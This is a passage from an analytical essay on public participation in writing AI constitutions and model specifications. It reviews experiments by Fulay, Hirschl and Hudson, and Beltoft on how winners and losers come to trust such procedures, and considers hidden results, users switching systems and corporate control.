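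These estimates are all for participants who had not taken the interview. Among those who had, the effect on trust was 0.53 lower, at only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested in the process, so they reacted worse to losing. One interviewed participant said that a favourable result would mean "they must have listened", but that an unfavourable one would not feel like being heard. If the researchers are right, asking people for long and personal contributions to an AI constitution could make the losers harder to satisfy. The interview by itself did, however, make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations.

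In the experiment, the researchers fixed the decision in advance and then selected which profiles to display so that the chart would agree with it. Supporters and opponents of the $30 minimum wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. This was a reasonable way to make everyone lose, but the chart therefore raised trust in a result that no majority had chosen. A company that wanted acceptance without giving up control could do the same. Perceived fairness can thus rise while designed fairness does not, as critics of the fair process effect feared.

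Because nobody won, the experiment cannot measure a winner-loser gap. The chart might have raised winners' trust just as much, leaving the gap unchanged, and we cannot compare the 0.71 with what a favourable decision would have added. The chart was also compared with a bare announcement, which several participants found opaque. A poor procedure is easier to improve than a decent one, and this applies equally to the Portuguese experiments, where openness replaced secrecy.

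### Taking part in writing a constitution

National constitutions are probably the closest political comparison. Drafters often invite the public to comment on a long text of general principles, then decide what to change. *A Fair Process Matters* (Hirschl and Hudson, 2024) reports that these comments rarely have much effect on the text, and tests whether taking part still makes people support the result.

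In their first experiment, 1,150 people in Australia, Britain, Ireland and Switzerland completed two surveys. In the first, they read five articles of an imaginary constitution, on subjects such as the right to life and term limits for legislators. Everyone except a control group voted on how each article should change, for example whether the right to life should permit or prohibit abortion. In the second survey, one group of voters learned that all five articles had changed the way they wanted, another learned that all five had gone the opposite way, and a third saw a random mixture.

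Neither the people who got everything they wanted nor those who got nothing differed detectably from the control group in their support for the constitution. If the pessimistic argument were right, the two groups should have differed widely from each other. The measure was meant to capture diffuse support, so the result could mean that commitment to a constitution doesn't depend on winning particular arguments about its wording.

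A less hopeful explanation is that many participants may have forgotten how they voted. People who got all five changes they asked for were less likely than the control group to say that the text included their views, which would be odd if they had noticed their success. The constitution was also imaginary, so even those who noticed had little reason to care.

People who won on some articles and lost on others supported the constitution slightly less than the control group, though the evidence is weak. Hirschl and Hudson suggest that a few victories may make the defeats more noticeable. Most participants in a real process would also win on some points and lose on others.

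In the second experiment, 1,299 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia read an entire draft of nearly 8,000 words, adapted from one that Iceland had written with public help in 2011. Three weeks later they read a version with minor revisions. Support increased when participants read how many people had taken part, what they had commented on and how carefully the drafters had dealt with the comments. Writing comments on the draft did not increase support overall, but it raised support among Canadians and lowered it among Americans.

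The two experiments differ in how easily people could tell whether they had won. One used five short articles, where each change was easy to see, and describing the process as fair had no significant effect. The other used a long document with 494 small edits, and the description worked. The drafters had not used the comments in the revised text, but hardly anyone could have known that. An AI constitution is more like the long document, which suggests that a company could gain support by describing its consultation as fair, whether or not the public had changed anything.

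Research on real constitutions is inconclusive about whether taking part in the process makes people more likely to accept the result. Hirschl and Hudson cite a study of Uganda in which participants did not regard the constitution as more legitimate than other people did. In Tunisia, participants were more supportive than other citizens, but people who already liked the project may have been more likely to join in. The public had no part in making Japan's 1946 constitution or Germany's 1949 constitution, and foreigners were heavily involved in drafting them, yet both now have wide support. Losers may therefore come to accept a document they had no part in if it serves them well for long enough.

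### Whether the losers could win later

None of these studies measured trust among the winners and losers of a real choice of AI values, so any prediction about the gap must depend partly on how that choice differs from elections and court cases.

One difference from elections is how often people decide. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, made what *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) calls a major update the following February, and changed it again after the survey that August. Frequent revision should narrow the gap, because losers who may win next time have a reason to comply. But a company revises its document when it chooses rather than on a fixed date, so losers can't easily estimate their chances. If the same group loses at every revision, the gap should widen, because that group is in much the same position as the opposition in a country where one party governs for decades.

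Beltoft and colleagues want AI constitutions to record such defeats. Their proposal is for publicly developed national models, with Denmark as the example. A provision would count as *settled* if deliberation produced agreement and as *contested* if a disagreement about values persisted between well-informed groups. For a contested provision, the constitution would contain a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing. The same body would draft all the texts so that nobody could weaken the minority's case by writing it badly. Later revisions could promote a minority text to the main one. If one group's position were always the minority text, anyone could see that the process was failing that group.

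On assisted dying, the main text might require neutral discussion while the minority text required the system to discourage the practice. Beltoft and colleagues do not specify what the system would then do. It could present both positions, use the main text by default but the minority text in some settings, or refer the matter to a person. If some services could use the minority text, the losers would have lost less, which should narrow the gap in trust. Only recording their view would probably narrow it less, since even-handed court opinions hardly raised fairness ratings.

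Beltoft and colleagues tested their process only in a computer simulation. The constitution remained stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. The simulation tested resistance to sabotage, but not how sincere people would react to losing.

### Results that people cannot see

Everyone learns who won an election, but an AI system's values show up gradually, in private conversations, so many losers would not notice that they had lost. This should keep the gap in trust narrow at first. The first constitution experiment fits that expectation, since the winners in it seem hardly to have noticed that they had won.

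It also makes people rely on what others tell them. After American elections, voters mostly trust the count in their own community and doubt it elsewhere. Users of an AI system might likewise find their own conversations reasonable but believe, after seeing a few shocking examples online, that the system lectures or misleads everyone else. If political leaders encouraged that belief, the gap could open suddenly among people who had been content.

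Hidden results also make it harder to prove that a procedure was honest. Losers can read a constitution, but they can't check for themselves that the company trained the model on that version, or that the training worked. A strange answer might come from the rule they opposed, from a flaw in the training or from chance. People who already distrust the company will tend to see such answers as confirming their suspicions. Hidden results may therefore protect existing trust but make lost trust hard to rebuild.

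### Two camps or many disputes

A presidential election divides voters into winners and losers on a single question, but an AI constitution covers many, from medical advice to political satire, and most people would win on some and lose on others.

The number of disputed rules matters less than whether the same people are on the same side each time. Suppose there are ten disputed rules and each person has an even chance of winning each one, independently of the others. Only about one person in 1,000 would lose all ten, and 89 per cent would win between three and seven, so the distinction between winners and losers would mean little. But if every dispute followed party lines, half of the people would win all ten and the other half would lose all ten, dividing them into winners and losers as an election does.

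Having many disputes should therefore narrow the gap if they stay separate. But people may not weigh their wins and losses evenly, as Democrats' low approval of the Supreme Court suggests. The executive order on "woke AI" encourages people to judge AI systems by which party they seem to favor. Once users associate a system with the other party, an answer they like about medicine may do little to change their minds.

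*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that OpenAI's earlier experiments with public input, funded under the name Democratic Inputs to AI, had difficulty combining opinions on polarizing issues. An agreed procedure would be most useful for those issues.

### Leaving for another system

Unlike a voter who dislikes the president, a user who dislikes a chatbot can often switch to another. Some users can also adjust the chatbot they have, and OpenAI lists customisability among its commitments. If losing affects people so little, they have less reason to resent the procedure, and the winner-loser gap should be narrower than after an election.

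Switching works best when people care mainly about the answers they get themselves. Somebody who thinks AI systems should discourage assisted dying is probably more worried about what those systems tell other people, and using a different chatbot doesn't help with that. People also can't always switch. Patients and employees have little say in which system their hospital or firm uses. For them, losing is closer to living under a government they voted against.

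Easy exit also weakens procedural agreement. Groups that lose a vote could move to systems with values they like, without calling the vote unfair. The gap in trust would be narrow because the losers had left, and the agreement would no longer bind the people it was meant to reconcile. That may be acceptable for matters of taste, but it is a failure if the purpose was to set a common rule, such as one on helping people build weapons.

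### A company in control

Elections and courts get their authority from public law, whereas a company that consults the public usually keeps the final decision. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. Beltoft and colleagues use the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein's distinction between consultation, which the powerful can ignore, and procedures that give citizens real power. They want organisers to be clear about which one they are offering, though they do not consider consultation illegitimate.

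Confusing the two could make losers angrier. Hirschl and Hudson cite a survey in which people who thought they had a strong voice but went unheard trusted the political system less than people who thought they had little voice but were heard. A company that advertises a public vote and then overrides it might therefore lose more trust than one that openly makes the decision itself.

It is less clear whether private control widens the gap. People who distrust the company may doubt the procedure even when they get what they want, which would lower winners' ratings as well as losers'. The gap could then be narrow because hardly anyone trusted the procedure. But people who start out neutral can't watch the company make its decision, so they have little besides the result by which to judge the procedure, and that would widen the gap.

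Private control also creates a risk that the company itself will change what was agreed. In Przeworski's model, losers accept defeat because the winner has to hold another election, which they might win. A company can consult the public once, publish a constitution and later rewrite it for commercial or political reasons. Even people whose views had prevailed in the consultation could not count on the result lasting, so they too would have less reason to honour the agreement when a later decision went against them. A binding commitment, such as a contract or a law that lets outsiders enforce the result, would address this more directly than a better explanation of how the company had consulted people.
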